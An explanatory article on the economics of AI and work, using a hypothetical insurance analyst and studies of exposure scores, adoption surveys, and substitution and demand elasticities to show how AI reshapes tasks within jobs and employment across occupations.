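# How AI changes work inside jobs and demand across occupations

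## Tasks, jobs and occupations

Artificial intelligence (AI) can change both the work people do in a job and how many people employers want in that job. A program that drafts documents or reads medical images takes over part of a person's work or lets them finish it sooner. Employers may then hire either more or fewer people in that line of work. Economists asked about the same effects with earlier machines, from computers to industrial robots. Much of the recent research concerns generative AI, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and produces text, code and images on request.

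In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon be better at reading scans. He was largely right about the software, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, and they spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans and help draft reports. Yet radiologists are in greater demand than before, and some hospitals have backlogs of over a month. An ageing population explains part of the increase, so the case is poor evidence that AI raised demand. But radiologists also compare findings with patient histories, decide how urgent a case is, talk to people about results and sign the report, and software that reads scans leaves most of that work to them.

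### The units

Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output. They distinguish a task from a skill, which is a capability the worker has. For example, a worker uses the skill of writing to perform the task of drafting a report.

The standard definitions of jobs and occupations come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. Its *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as the tasks and duties that one person carries out, or should carry out, for an employer or in self-employment. An occupation is a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are very similar. Employment data rarely record individual tasks, so researchers usually have to treat an occupation within a firm, such as the accountants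 at one bank, as the job.

Within-job change is a change in a job's tasks, or in the time spent on each, while the title stays the same. Across-occupation change is a shift in employment or hiring from one occupation to another. Official statistics can count one as the other. US agencies classify workers by their duties, not their titles, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification Frequently Asked Questions*. A worker whose duties fit two occupations is counted in the one that requires more skill or, if the skill is about equal, the one that takes up more of the week. Suppose a clerk spends three days a week on data entry and two on customer complaints, and AI takes over most of the data entry. The next survey may count the clerk in a different occupation, even though the clerk still has the same job.

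### One worker, from the task to the region

Ruth, a hypothetical worker, is one of 20 operations analysts at an insurance company. She spends 15 of her 40 hours a week drafting reports on claims, and the rest checking figures, chasing other departments for data and explaining the results to managers. The company then buys an AI system that writes the drafts. Ruth still has to correct them, which takes three hours a week.

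Human time spent on the drafting task falls from 15 hours to three, but the effect on Ruth's week depends on how she uses the other 12. She might check the figures more carefully, produce more reports, or take on something new, such as testing the AI's drafts for errors. The shorter drafting time and her new use of those hours are both within-job changes.

If the other analysts save as much time as Ruth does, work that used to take 40 hours now takes 28. Fourteen analysts can now do the work of 20, each producing about 43 per cent more. If managers want no more reports than before, the company has six more analysts than it needs. If cheaper reports lead managers to order 50 per cent more, it needs 21 analysts. Output per worker is the same in both cases, so a productivity gain alone doesn't determine how many analysts the company needs. *AI and jobs*, a literature review by del Rio-Chanona,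 Ernst and colleagues (2025), puts productivity gains at roughly 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments, but neither range is an estimate of jobs gained or lost.

Operations analysts also work in banks, hospitals and city governments, so national employment in the occupation has to be counted separately. If Ruth's company wins customers from slower insurers, it might hire analysts while those insurers lay off a larger number, so its headcount would rise as the national figure fell. The insurance industry also employs adjusters, actuaries and sales staff, so it can grow while employing fewer analysts if cheaper administration lowers premiums and people buy more insurance. Regional employment depends on where these changes happen. The town with the back office may lose jobs while another town gains them, and shops in the first town may lose customers,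 including people who never used AI.

For this reason, we need to say which level we mean when we call AI a "substitute" or a "complement". AI substitutes for labour at a given level if cheaper or better AI lowers demand for labour there, and complements it if demand rises. In Ruth's company, AI substitutes for human drafting but may well complement checking, since someone has to check the extra drafts. If managers want no more reports than before, AI substitutes for analysts as a group. In that case, AI augments the job, because each remaining analyst gets more done, and also reduces the occupation, because the company employs 14 analysts instead of 20.

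### Where the task approach came from

By 2000 economists knew that firms and industries with more computers also employed more college graduates, but the correlation alone did not show why. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) looked for an explanation in the tasks computers perform. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks but make them more valuable in "nonroutine" ones, such as solving new problems or handling complex communication. A machine can replace a worker in a task without copying everything the worker did. They pointed out that cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work but could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

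Their model fits in one line:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much nonroutine work matters in production. Routine labour and computers are added together to give the total routine input, so employers can substitute one for the other. Nonroutine labour multiplies that total, so computers complement it, and an hour of nonroutine work produces more when there is more routine input. When computers get cheaper, the wage for routine work falls too, because no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs. Firms use more routine input, but all of the increase comes from computers. Pay for nonroutine work rises relative to routine pay, and workers who are nearly as good at nonroutine tasks move to them.

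Computers can do many more kinds of tasks now than in 2003, when the paper stated that very few computer technologies could form persuasive arguments. Writing Ruth's reports would then clearly have counted as human work. Researchers still ask about tasks before they ask about jobs.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, built a broader account of labour demand on the same base, with three effects. The displacement effect occurs when machines or software take over tasks that people used to perform. The productivity effect occurs when cheaper production increases demand for people in the remaining tasks. The reinstatement effect occurs when technology creates new tasks in which people have the advantage. At Ruth's company, the AI's drafting is displacement, extra orders for reports would bring the productivity effect, and testing the drafts for errors would be a small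 reinstatement effect.

The formal version places an industry's tasks on a line one unit long, from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest case, where every task always earns the same share of value added, labour's share is N − I. Total pay, or the wage bill, is that share multiplied by value added. If N = 1 and I = 0.4, labour gets 60 per cent. If automation then raises I to 0.5, labour's share falls to 50 per cent, and value added has to grow by a fifth to keep the wage bill unchanged. New tasks that raise N to 1.1 would bring the share back to 60 per cent.

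Growth of that size is not guaranteed. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that labour demand can fall when a technology is only slightly better than the workers it replaces, especially if those workers were low-paid, because it displaces many workers but saves little money. But they also cite their earlier work, which found that about half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

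The model predicts the wage bill, which is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo leave open how much of a change in the wage bill comes from employment and how much from pay, because that depends on how readily people enter or leave the work when pay changes and on imperfections in the labour market. Employment in an occupation can therefore hold steady while pay falls. It can also grow while pay falls, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues say can happen when a technology gives more people access to an expert's skill.

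### How an exposure score is built

To apply this to a whole economy, researchers usually use exposure scores to estimate which tasks AI could affect. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) and are based on 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 judged whether a large language model (AI that generates text) would cut the time for a piece of work by at least half with no loss of quality. E0 means no, E1 means yes with a chatbot alone, and E2 means yes, but only with additional software built around the model. In the main measure, E1 counts as 1, E2 as 0.5 and E0 as 0. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" counting double.

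For Ruth's occupation, with invented ratings, the sum looks like this:

| Task | Rating | Credit | Weight | Credit × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting reports | E1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Checking figures against company records | E2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Explaining results to managers | E0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Filing records | E2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Training new staff | E0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 8 | 3.5 |

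The score is 3.5 divided by 8, or 0.44. With no credit for E2 it would be 0.25, and with full credit 0.63. The half credit is a convention. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the 2023 scores with other values for this credit and counted the US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5. They found 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. Any count of "exposed" workers therefore depends on how much credit is given for software that did not exist when the raters did their work.

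Averaging also ignores how tasks depend on each other. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) warns that two occupations with the same average may fare differently if one task has to wait for another or a single task holds up the rest.

Eloundou and colleagues state explicitly that their score does not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that displaces one. The score also does not measure adoption, meaning actual use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries and found that 12 per cent used generative AI in their jobs, with national figures ranging from under 3 per cent to about a quarter. Exposure strongly predicted use, especially among workers with degrees and those with a say in workplace decisions. Use also changes much faster than a list of tasks does. Henseke cites US surveys in which the share of workers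 using generative AI on the job rose from 26 per cent in late 2024 to 43 per cent by early 2026. Occupations can also rank differently on the two measures, and a research review from Brookings, the Washington think tank, notes that several clerical occupations are high on exposure and low on use.

When researchers give each occupation one score and keep it for years, they also miss changes within jobs, however large. Ruth now spends three hours a week drafting instead of 15, but her occupation still scores 0.44 because the score uses the old ratings and weights. With fixed scores, the average exposure of the workforce can change only when people move between occupations.

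Autor and colleagues faced this problem when they studied computers. When they held each occupation's task scores at their 1977 values, they could see only shifts of employment between occupations, which they called the extensive margin. To see changes inside occupations, the intensive margin, they needed the 1991 revision of the government's job descriptions. Shifts in tasks explained about 60 per cent of the estimated rise in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and changes within occupations that kept the same name made up almost half of that.

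Tasks could be scored again every year or two, but a difference between an old score and a new one would mix changes in the work with changes in what AI can do and in who, or what, did the rating. O\*NET has re-rated, dropped and added tasks in twelve quarterly updates since 2023, according to Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) in *AI Exposure Scores*. New scores also need new raters, and those can disagree widely. Lund and colleagues describe a replication by Yin and colleagues that gave the 2023 rating instructions to three newer AI models, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 from one model to another. Court reporters score 0.96 in the 2023 ratings and 0.21 in one version of the index by Mouchel and colleagues, though court reporting probably did not change that much in three years. Mouchel and colleagues used different models and an updated rubric and, for that version, weighted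 the models' ratings to fit recorded use of the chatbot Claude.

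## Changes in the work done inside a job

An exposure score measures what AI could do, so researchers who want to know how a job has changed need a record of the work done. Ideally, they would have each worker's timesheets from before and after AI arrived. Here is an invented example for Ruth, in which the AI system now also collects the data she used to chase other departments for.

| Ruth's week | Hours before | Hours after |
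|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 15 | 3 |
| Chasing departments for data | 6 | 0 |
| Checking figures | 11 | 18 |
| Explaining results to managers | 8 | 13 |
| Testing the AI system | 0 | 4 |
| Resting | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

The work inside a job can change in four ways, and all four happen in Ruth's week. She no longer chases data, and she writes reports in less time. She spends more time checking and explaining, which she already did, and she has a new task, testing the AI system. Of the 18 hours she saves on reports and data, she spends 12 checking and explaining, four testing and two resting.

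AI can make a task faster even as a worker spends more hours a week on it. If Ruth used to write five reports a week at three hours each, she spent 15 hours a week on them. If AI cuts each report to 36 minutes but her managers now order 30 a week, she spends 18 hours. "Takes less time" therefore has to mean less time per report.

The two hours of rest are a harder case. Ruth's job has still changed, because her reports take less time, but she did not spend those two hours on another task. If she had rested for all 18 hours she saved, her employer would have seen the same output and paid hours as before.

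It is also unclear how to count the three hours Ruth spends correcting the AI's drafts. If a study lists preparing reports as one task, that task now takes less time. If it lists writing a draft and correcting someone else's draft separately, Ruth has lost the first task and gained the second. Both descriptions are right, but a more detailed list produces more lost tasks and more new ones, so counts from two studies are comparable only if their lists are about equally detailed.

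Finally, suppose the company changes Ruth's title to "AI operations specialist" without changing her work. US agencies would leave her in the same occupation because they classify by duties, but a researcher who tracks titles in job advertisements would see one job disappear and another appear.

### The shift away from routine work

Researchers rarely have data as good as Ruth's timesheet. O\*NET and its predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), give one description for each occupation, so they cannot show how work differs among people in the same occupation. The DOT is also poor for tracking change because its revisions did not cover every occupation.

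Spitz-Oener, in *Technical change, job tasks, and rising educational demands* (2006), used four rounds of a survey of West German workers between 1979 and 1999. She sorted their activities into five types, including routine cognitive tasks such as bookkeeping and nonroutine interactive ones such as negotiating. Nearly all of the change in the mix of tasks took place within occupations, and occupations that computerised quickly changed most. Changes within occupations accounted for only about 36 per cent of the rise in workers' education, which suggests that an occupation's tasks can change a good deal without employers asking for more schooling.

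*Changes in workplace tasks in Germany*, a study of the same survey series, found that the task questions are not readily comparable from one round to the next. The result above measures change within an occupation by comparing answers from two rounds, so a change in the questions can look like a change in the work.

Job advertisements don't have that problem, and newspapers printed them continuously. For *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (2019), Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues collected 7.8 million advertisements from the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They counted words linked to Spitz-Oener's five types of task and used software to assign each advertisement to an occupation. To isolate change within occupations, they held each occupation's share of employment at its 1950 level and let only the wording of the advertisements change.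 They attributed the rest of the overall change to employment moving between occupations.

| Type of task | Mentions per 1,000 words, 1950 | Change by 2000 | Share of change within occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | 2.77 | +3.11 | 87% |
| Nonroutine interactive | 5.06 | +2.33 | 74% |
| Nonroutine manual | 0.91 | −0.16 | 103% |
| Routine cognitive | 1.89 | −1.04 | 102% |
| Routine manual | 0.97 | −0.91 | 85% |

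A share above 100 per cent means that employment shifts between occupations slightly offset the change within them. Across all five types, 88 per cent of the change happened within occupations. Advertisements for machinists, for example, began to mention computer-controlled machine tools in the 1980s. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, mentions of routine manual tasks in these advertisements fell from 5.5 to 3.4 per 1,000 words, while mentions of analytic tasks nearly doubled.

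The exact figure may be off because advertisements don't measure how much time workers spend on each task, and employers may make a job sound better than it is to attract applicants. These newspapers also carried relatively few advertisements for construction, production and transport jobs. Another limitation is that advertisements describe new jobs rather than the ones people already hold. But when Atalay and colleagues estimated the tasks of existing jobs as well, more than four-fifths of the change was still within job titles.

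The software that assigned occupation codes may be a more serious problem. On recent online advertisements with a known occupation, it picked the right detailed code only 36 per cent of the time. Such errors blur the differences between occupations and could make the share of change within them look too large. Reassuringly, the share was also 88 per cent when Atalay and colleagues used job titles, which depend less on those codes.

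Autor and colleagues, using the DOT, had put the share within occupations at almost half. But they were explaining a different outcome, the demand for college graduates, and the DOT's out-of-date job descriptions would have hidden some of the change within occupations. The newspaper data also reproduce their finding that employment moved from routine to nonroutine occupations, so work was changing both within and across occupations. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020) found that changes within occupations still accounted for most of the change in what workers did in the United States from 2005 to 2015. One reason was that an occupation's initial level of automation or repetitiveness was only weakly related to its later growth or decline.

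### Who uses generative AI, and for which tasks

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of generative AI use at the level of tasks. The survey covered about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each of four online rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Employed respondents gave their occupation and saw the ten activities ranked most important for it in O\*NET data. They ticked the activities they did, 4.7 on average, and then those they regularly used generative AI for. A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing it who use AI for it.

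The respondents came from a commercial panel, not a random sample, but Bick and colleagues weighted them to match the government's main household survey. The results were fairly stable across survey rounds, with correlations of about 0.8 for adoption rates by occupation and 0.75 for adoption rates by task.

By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Across all four survey rounds, the rate ranged from 87 per cent among computer and information research scientists to 5 per cent among animal caretakers. By task, use was highest for reading documents for technical information and preparing research reports, both at about 61 per cent, while no one in the sample used it to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients.

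Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 80 per cent of occupations, weighted by number of workers, had adoption rates above 20 per cent. But in about 60 per cent of occupations, and for 97 per cent of tasks, fewer than half of workers used AI. Adoption exceeded 70 per cent in about 15 per cent of occupations, but not for any task. Rates are higher for occupations than for tasks because a worker who uses AI for any part of the job counts as a user.

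The survey also provides a test of the exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues. How well they predict actual use turns out to depend heavily on the credit given to tasks that need additional software:

| Credit for tasks that need additional software | Variation in adoption explained, across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 7% |
| Half | 40% | 34% |
| Full | 50% | 44% |

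Even the full-credit score differs widely from actual use in some occupations. It predicts that 54 per cent of receptionists use generative AI, but only 8 per cent do. For insurance claims clerks, the prediction is 61 per cent and the actual figure is 34. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidentiality rules, standardised procedures and weaker technical skills limit clerical workers' use, while people with more freedom at work, such as chief executives, adopt more than their scores predict. They did not test these explanations. Some of the gaps may also be noise, since an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included. For construction equipment operators, for instance, the prediction was 20 per cent and the measured figure was 61.

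Scores do much worse at predicting which individuals use AI. A worker's occupation explains about 18 per cent of the variation between people, and the full-credit score explains 8 per cent. The exact task explains only 11 per cent of the variation in whether a person uses AI for it. When Bick and colleagues added a separate control for each person, the figure rose to 44 per cent, so some people use AI across their work while others doing the same tasks hardly use it. Age, sex, race and education account for little of this difference between people.

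Experience may explain more of the difference in how many tasks people use AI for. Among users in similar jobs, those who had already been using generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. The earlier users could simply be keener on technology, so Bick and colleagues predicted each person's AI use for their other tasks from how often other people used AI for those tasks, so that the prediction did not depend on the person's own choices. A predicted rise of 10 percentage points in use for the other tasks went with a rise of 5.4 to 7 points for the task in question. This fits with people learning on one task and carrying the skill to the next. The method assumes that enthusiasts do not end up with more tasks suited to AI than their colleagues do. When the researchers compared only people in the same detailed occupation, too little variation remained for a reliable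 test.

### Why differences between colleagues matter

Suppose 40 per cent of operations analysts each save ten hours a week with AI and the others save nothing. The average saving is four hours, the same as if every analyst had saved four, but a minority now have very different jobs while the rest have the same job as before. A study that gives each occupation a single score cannot distinguish these two cases, so it may report a small average change when the change among AI users is large.

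Workers who use AI probably differed from non-users in the same occupation before AI arrived, so comparing the two groups may not show what AI changed. *Putting tasks to the test*, based on a representative survey, found that tasks vary substantially among people in the same occupation and help predict which of them earn more. If analysts who write many reports are the ones who adopt AI, a pay gap between users and non-users may have existed before they adopted it.

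For each task, Bick and colleagues asked whether people use AI, not how many hours the task takes, so their data cannot show freed time moving to other tasks. A task list drawn from O\*NET also leaves out many tasks that AI has created. Ruth could tick the preparation of reports, but she might find nothing for testing the AI system. People may also not notice AI built into other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound.

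Conversations on AI companies' platforms are a more direct record of use than surveys. They include requests that a worker might forget to report, but contain nothing about people who don't use the product. A task's share of chats also doesn't measure how many workers use AI for it, because the share depends on how many people do the task, how many of those use AI for it, and how many chats each use takes. If a worker needs ten chats to draft a report and one to check a figure, drafting will look ten times as common as checking, even though she did each once.

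The logs also usually omit the user's occupation, which makes it hard to tell which task a chat belongs to. OpenAI assigned more than 15 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations it classified to editing written material, but only 2.4 per cent of US workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Far more people edit, but O\*NET treats their editing as part of a larger task, such as drafting a legal document. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and found that the shares of AI use by detailed task had a correlation of no more than 0.4 between any two of the four sources. Grouping the tasks into nine broad categories made some sources agree more closely, but Microsoft's data still matched the others poorly.

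### Handing over work and saving time

Workers can ask AI for a suggestion or let it do a whole task. The polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed working Americans about both uses in July 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports that, across tasks AI did in part or in full, workers used 66 per cent of its output as it came or with minor revisions. They left only 6 per cent entirely unchanged, so people still correct most of the work they hand to AI. Light editing does not prove that the output was good, since a busy worker may let a weak draft through. Epoch AI also found no consistent relationship between the amount of editing and the time saved.

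An earlier poll came closer to measuring lost and new tasks. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that 27 per cent of employed people who used AI at work said it had replaced tasks, and 21 per cent said it had created new ones. These are shares of people, so someone who lost a ten-minute chore counts as much as someone who lost half a week's work.

Estimates of time saved are mostly modest. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a quarter of people who had used AI at work in the previous week said it had saved them less than an hour. Another 31 per cent said one to two hours, 15 per cent said three to four, and 15 per cent said more than that. The survey asked how many extra hours they would have needed to finish their work without AI, so a worker would give the same answer whether she spent the saved time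 checking figures or resting.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to employment records. Average time savings were 3 per cent, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. They found no significant effect on recorded hours in any occupation and could rule out effects larger than 1 per cent. If both figures describe the same people, no more than about a third of the saved time became shorter recorded hours. Workers spent the rest on other tasks, including some that the chatbots had created, or took it as slack during the working day. Recorded hours don't show how much went to each.

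## Why an occupation can grow or shrink when AI saves labour

Time saved with AI changes employment only if the employer pays for fewer hours per unit of output. Each unit then costs less to make, so companies that compete for customers lower their prices, and customers buy more. The occupation grows if making the extra units takes more labour than AI saved on the original ones, and shrinks if it takes less.

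Suppose Ruth and her 19 fellow analysts work for a company that sells claims reports to insurers at $100 each. Analysts' pay makes up $60 of the price and other costs $40. AI cuts the analysts' time per report by 30 per cent. The AI is free, wages stay the same, and the company passes the whole saving on to its customers. Pay per report falls to $42, so the price falls to $82, a drop of 18 per cent.

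The demand elasticity is the percentage rise in sales for each 1 per cent fall in price. If it has the same value, ε, at every price, then:

Employment after ÷ employment before = 0.7 × 0.82^(−ε)

The 0.7 is the labour that each report still needs, and 0.82^(−ε) is the growth in sales.

| Demand elasticity | Change in reports sold | Analysts needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +10% | 15.5 | −23% |
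| 1 | +22% | 17.1 | −15% |
| 1.8 | +43% | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | +49% | 20.8 | +4% |

The break-even elasticity is about 1.8. At an elasticity of 1, customers spend as much on reports as before, but demand for analysts' work still falls because their share of each dollar has dropped from 60 cents to 51.

For a very small saving, the break-even is 1 divided by labour's share of cost. Here, a 1 per cent saving in labour lowers the price by only 0.6 per cent, so sales have to rise by 1.67 per cent for each 1 per cent off the price to break even. The break-even is somewhat higher for a saving as large as 30 per cent.

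### Relaxing the assumptions

Most of the assumptions in this example favour employment. The next table changes them one at a time while keeping the labour saving at 30 per cent.

| Version of the example | New price | Break-even elasticity | Employment if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $82 | 1.8 | +4% |
| AI costs $6 a report | $88 | 2.8 | −10% |
| Company keeps half the saving as profit | $91 | 3.8 | −15% |
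| Labour is 20% of cost, not 60% | $94 | 5.8 | −21% |
| Labour is the entire cost | $70 | 1 | +43% |

If the AI cost $18 a report, it would use up the entire saving, so the price would stay at $100 and employment would fall by 30 per cent whatever the elasticity. This is an extreme form of the case that worried Acemoglu and Restrepo, in which a machine is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces.

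A company with few competitors has less reason to cut its prices. Its owners may spend the extra profit on other things, which creates work, but probably not for analysts. Labour's share of cost also matters, because customers respond to the whole price. If analysts account for only a fifth of that price, even a large saving in their time lowers it only slightly.

Wages are also likely to change. If employers want fewer analysts, pay may fall, which makes reports even cheaper and saves some of the jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 per cent pay cut would reduce job losses from 23 to 21 per cent. Employers who want more analysts may have to offer higher pay, which uses up part of the saving.

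AI can also change the quality of the product. Insurers might buy more reports at the same price if the reports were better. In other occupations, higher quality reduces the amount of work. For example, a support agent who solves a problem the first time does not get a second call about it.

The elasticity varies by product and buyer. If the law required exactly one report per claim, a lower price would hardly raise sales. A single company usually faces a higher elasticity than the whole industry because it can take customers from its rivals, but customers switching between companies adds no work to the occupation as a whole. The elasticity may also fall as a product gets cheaper and people have as much of it as they want.

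Demand for cloth was very strong in the 19th century. Power looms eliminated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard, according to economist James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015), so each weaver had to make 50 times as much cloth to stay fully employed. Prices fell, people bought far more cloth, and the number of factory weaving jobs rose. That number excludes people who wove by hand at home, so it does not show that total weaving employment rose.

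### Substitution and demand

So far the 30 per cent saving has been a given, but employers decide how much work to hand to machines, and they hand over more as machines improve. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, built a model of the whole economy that includes this choice. In each occupation, workers and machines together produce an output, and customers divide their spending among the outputs of all the occupations. Three elasticities determine the results:

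- σ, the substitution elasticity, measures how readily employers switch from workers to machines when machines become cheaper relative to workers.
- ψ, the demand elasticity, measures how strongly demand for an occupation's output responds to its price. It does the same job as ε above.
- κ, the reallocation elasticity, measures how readily workers change occupation when relative pay changes.

Employment depends on labour per unit of output and on the amount of output. In the model, labour per unit is proportional to (P/w)^σ, where P is the cost of a unit and w is the wage. Output is proportional to P^(−ψ). Multiplying the two gives:

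Labour demand ∝ w^(−σ) × P^(σ−ψ)

Suppose better machines lower P by 1 per cent while the wage stays the same. Labour per unit falls by about σ per cent and output rises by about ψ per cent, so demand for labour changes by about ψ − σ per cent. Machines and workers are complements in that occupation if ψ is larger, and substitutes if σ is larger. The break-even of 1.8 in the example is the σ implied by a 30 per cent fall in labour per unit alongside an 18 per cent fall in price.

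The same comparison applies to departments and whole companies. Machines complement a department's workers if the rest of the company responds to the department's lower costs more strongly than the department replaces workers with machines. They complement the company's workforce if customers respond to its lower prices more strongly than the company replaces workers with machines. The result can differ between levels, so an insurer can employ fewer analysts but more people overall.

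This version of the rule treats an occupation's work as a single product. The rule needs a further step for jobs with several tasks, because AI may speed up only some of them.

### What mobility between occupations adds

If σ is larger than ψ, demand for labour in the affected occupation falls relative to other occupations. Workers' mobility then determines how much of the fall shows up in pay and how much in employment. For any two occupations, Carpena and Galle derive:

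ln(change in relative pay) = [(σ − ψ) ÷ (κ + σ − 1)] × ln(change in relative cost)

Each change is the value after divided by the value before, and "pay" means pay for the same amount of work. The numerator of the fraction determines whether relative pay rises or falls. The κ in the denominator makes the change smaller, because people leave an occupation where pay is falling and those who stay become scarcer. In the simplest version of the model, the log change in relative employment is κ times the log change in relative pay.

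Their illustrative values are 1.95 for σ and 1.34 for ψ. Suppose AI lowers an occupation's unit cost by 10 per cent relative to another's. The table uses the lowest and highest mobility that Carpena and Galle estimated for any age group.

| κ | Change in relative pay | Change in relative employment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.7% | −3.8% |
| 5.4 | −1.0% | −5.3% |

When workers can change occupations more easily, pay falls less and more of them leave. Steady pay in an exposed occupation is therefore weak evidence that AI has left demand for its workers unchanged. The people who leave compete for jobs elsewhere and hold down pay there, especially in occupations they can easily enter.

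Carpena and Galle estimated mobility from US data for 2000 to 2007 and found that it declines with age. For moves between routine and nonroutine occupations, the elasticity was 5.4 for workers under 33 and 1.4 for those over 46. The figure for younger workers is imprecise, with a standard error of about 2.

In the model, pay can also fall in absolute terms. In one simulation, machines became 10 per cent more productive in an occupation with a tenth of all employment. When σ was about 2 or higher, real wages in that occupation fell, even though the economy as a whole became more productive.

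To apply the model to large language models, Carpena and Galle divided the US workforce into nine broad occupations. They took the productivity gain from an experiment in which consultants with access to GPT-4 finished tasks 25.1 per cent faster, and scaled it by each occupation's exposure. They kept ψ at 1.34 for every occupation. Since nobody had measured σ for language models, they assumed values from 0.9 to 3, with higher values for occupations where people more often hand whole tasks to Claude than work through them with it.

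Real wages rose in all nine occupations, by about 3.5 per cent for scientific technicians, 3.6 per cent for administrative staff and 4.8 per cent for mechanics and transport workers. The technicians' share of employment fell by 2.5 per cent, and the share of mechanics and transport workers rose by almost 1.5 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed elasticities. Carpena and Galle chose their range for σ partly to fit studies that had found falling demand for labour where AI automates work, so the shrinking occupations in their results largely reflect that choice and are not separate evidence of job losses. They also use a single ψ for all nine occupations, so their results can't show customers wanting much more of one kind of work when it gets cheaper and hardly any more of another.

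### From single plants to a whole industry

An industry can also replace labour with capital without any firm doing so. If wages rise, a highly automated factory's costs increase less than those of a factory that relies on workers. The automated factory can then raise its prices by less and gain sales, so the industry uses less labour for each unit of capital even if neither factory changes its methods.

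Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, combined this shift with substitution inside each plant. They start with capital's share of cost in the industry, α, which is the average of the plants' own shares, α_i, weighted by each plant's share of total spending on capital and labour, θ_i. When wages rise relative to the cost of capital, α changes because plants change their methods and because some plants grow at the expense of others. In the simplest case, the industry's elasticity of substitution is:

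σ_agg = (1 − χ)σ + χε

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution inside a plant and ε is the elasticity of demand for one plant's product. The weight χ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital:

χ = Σ θ_i(α_i − α)² ÷ [α(1 − α)]

If all plants use the same mix of capital and labour, χ is 0 and none of the substitution takes place through shifts in sales between plants. If some plants use only capital and the rest use only labour, χ is 1 and all of the substitution takes place that way.

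In an industry with two plants of equal size, capital might make up 30 per cent of cost in one and 50 per cent in the other, so α is 0.4 and χ is 0.01 ÷ 0.24, or about 0.04. With σ at 0.4 and ε at 4, the industry's elasticity is 0.55, and the shift of sales between plants accounts for about 30 per cent of it. If the capital shares were 10 and 70 per cent instead, χ would be 0.375 and the industry's elasticity would be 1.75, more than three times as high, even though each plant would be as slow to replace workers as before.

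Oberfield and Raval used wage differences between areas to estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in US manufacturing. Their estimates were roughly 0.3 to 0.5 within plants and 0.5 to 0.7 for the whole sector. Shifts between plants, which a study of individual plants would miss, made up about a third of total substitution.

The formula matters for AI because firms adopt AI unevenly. If some firms use it for most of their work while others barely use it, χ could be large, and much of AI's effect on labour would come from customers moving between firms. But the formula gives only the mix of capital and labour. Whether the industry employs more people when capital gets cheaper depends on how σ_agg compares with the elasticity of demand for the industry's product. This is the same rule as before, applied to the whole industry.

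Some new technologies do more than make capital cheaper. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, cheaper capital raises labour's share of income, because firms don't buy enough extra capital to offset its lower price. Yet that share fell by more than 15 percentage points in US manufacturing over several decades. Oberfield and Raval attribute the decline to changes in technology that reduced demand for labour relative to capital, not to cheaper capital. If AI mainly takes over tasks that machines could not do before, we can learn little from their estimates about how many workers it will replace.

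### Bank tellers

Bank tellers are the usual example of an occupation that survived automation. Cash machines (ATMs) began to take over part of their work in the 1970s. In the average urban market, the number of tellers needed to run a branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, according to Bessen. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Tellers also handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, particularly small businesses, and selling them financial services.

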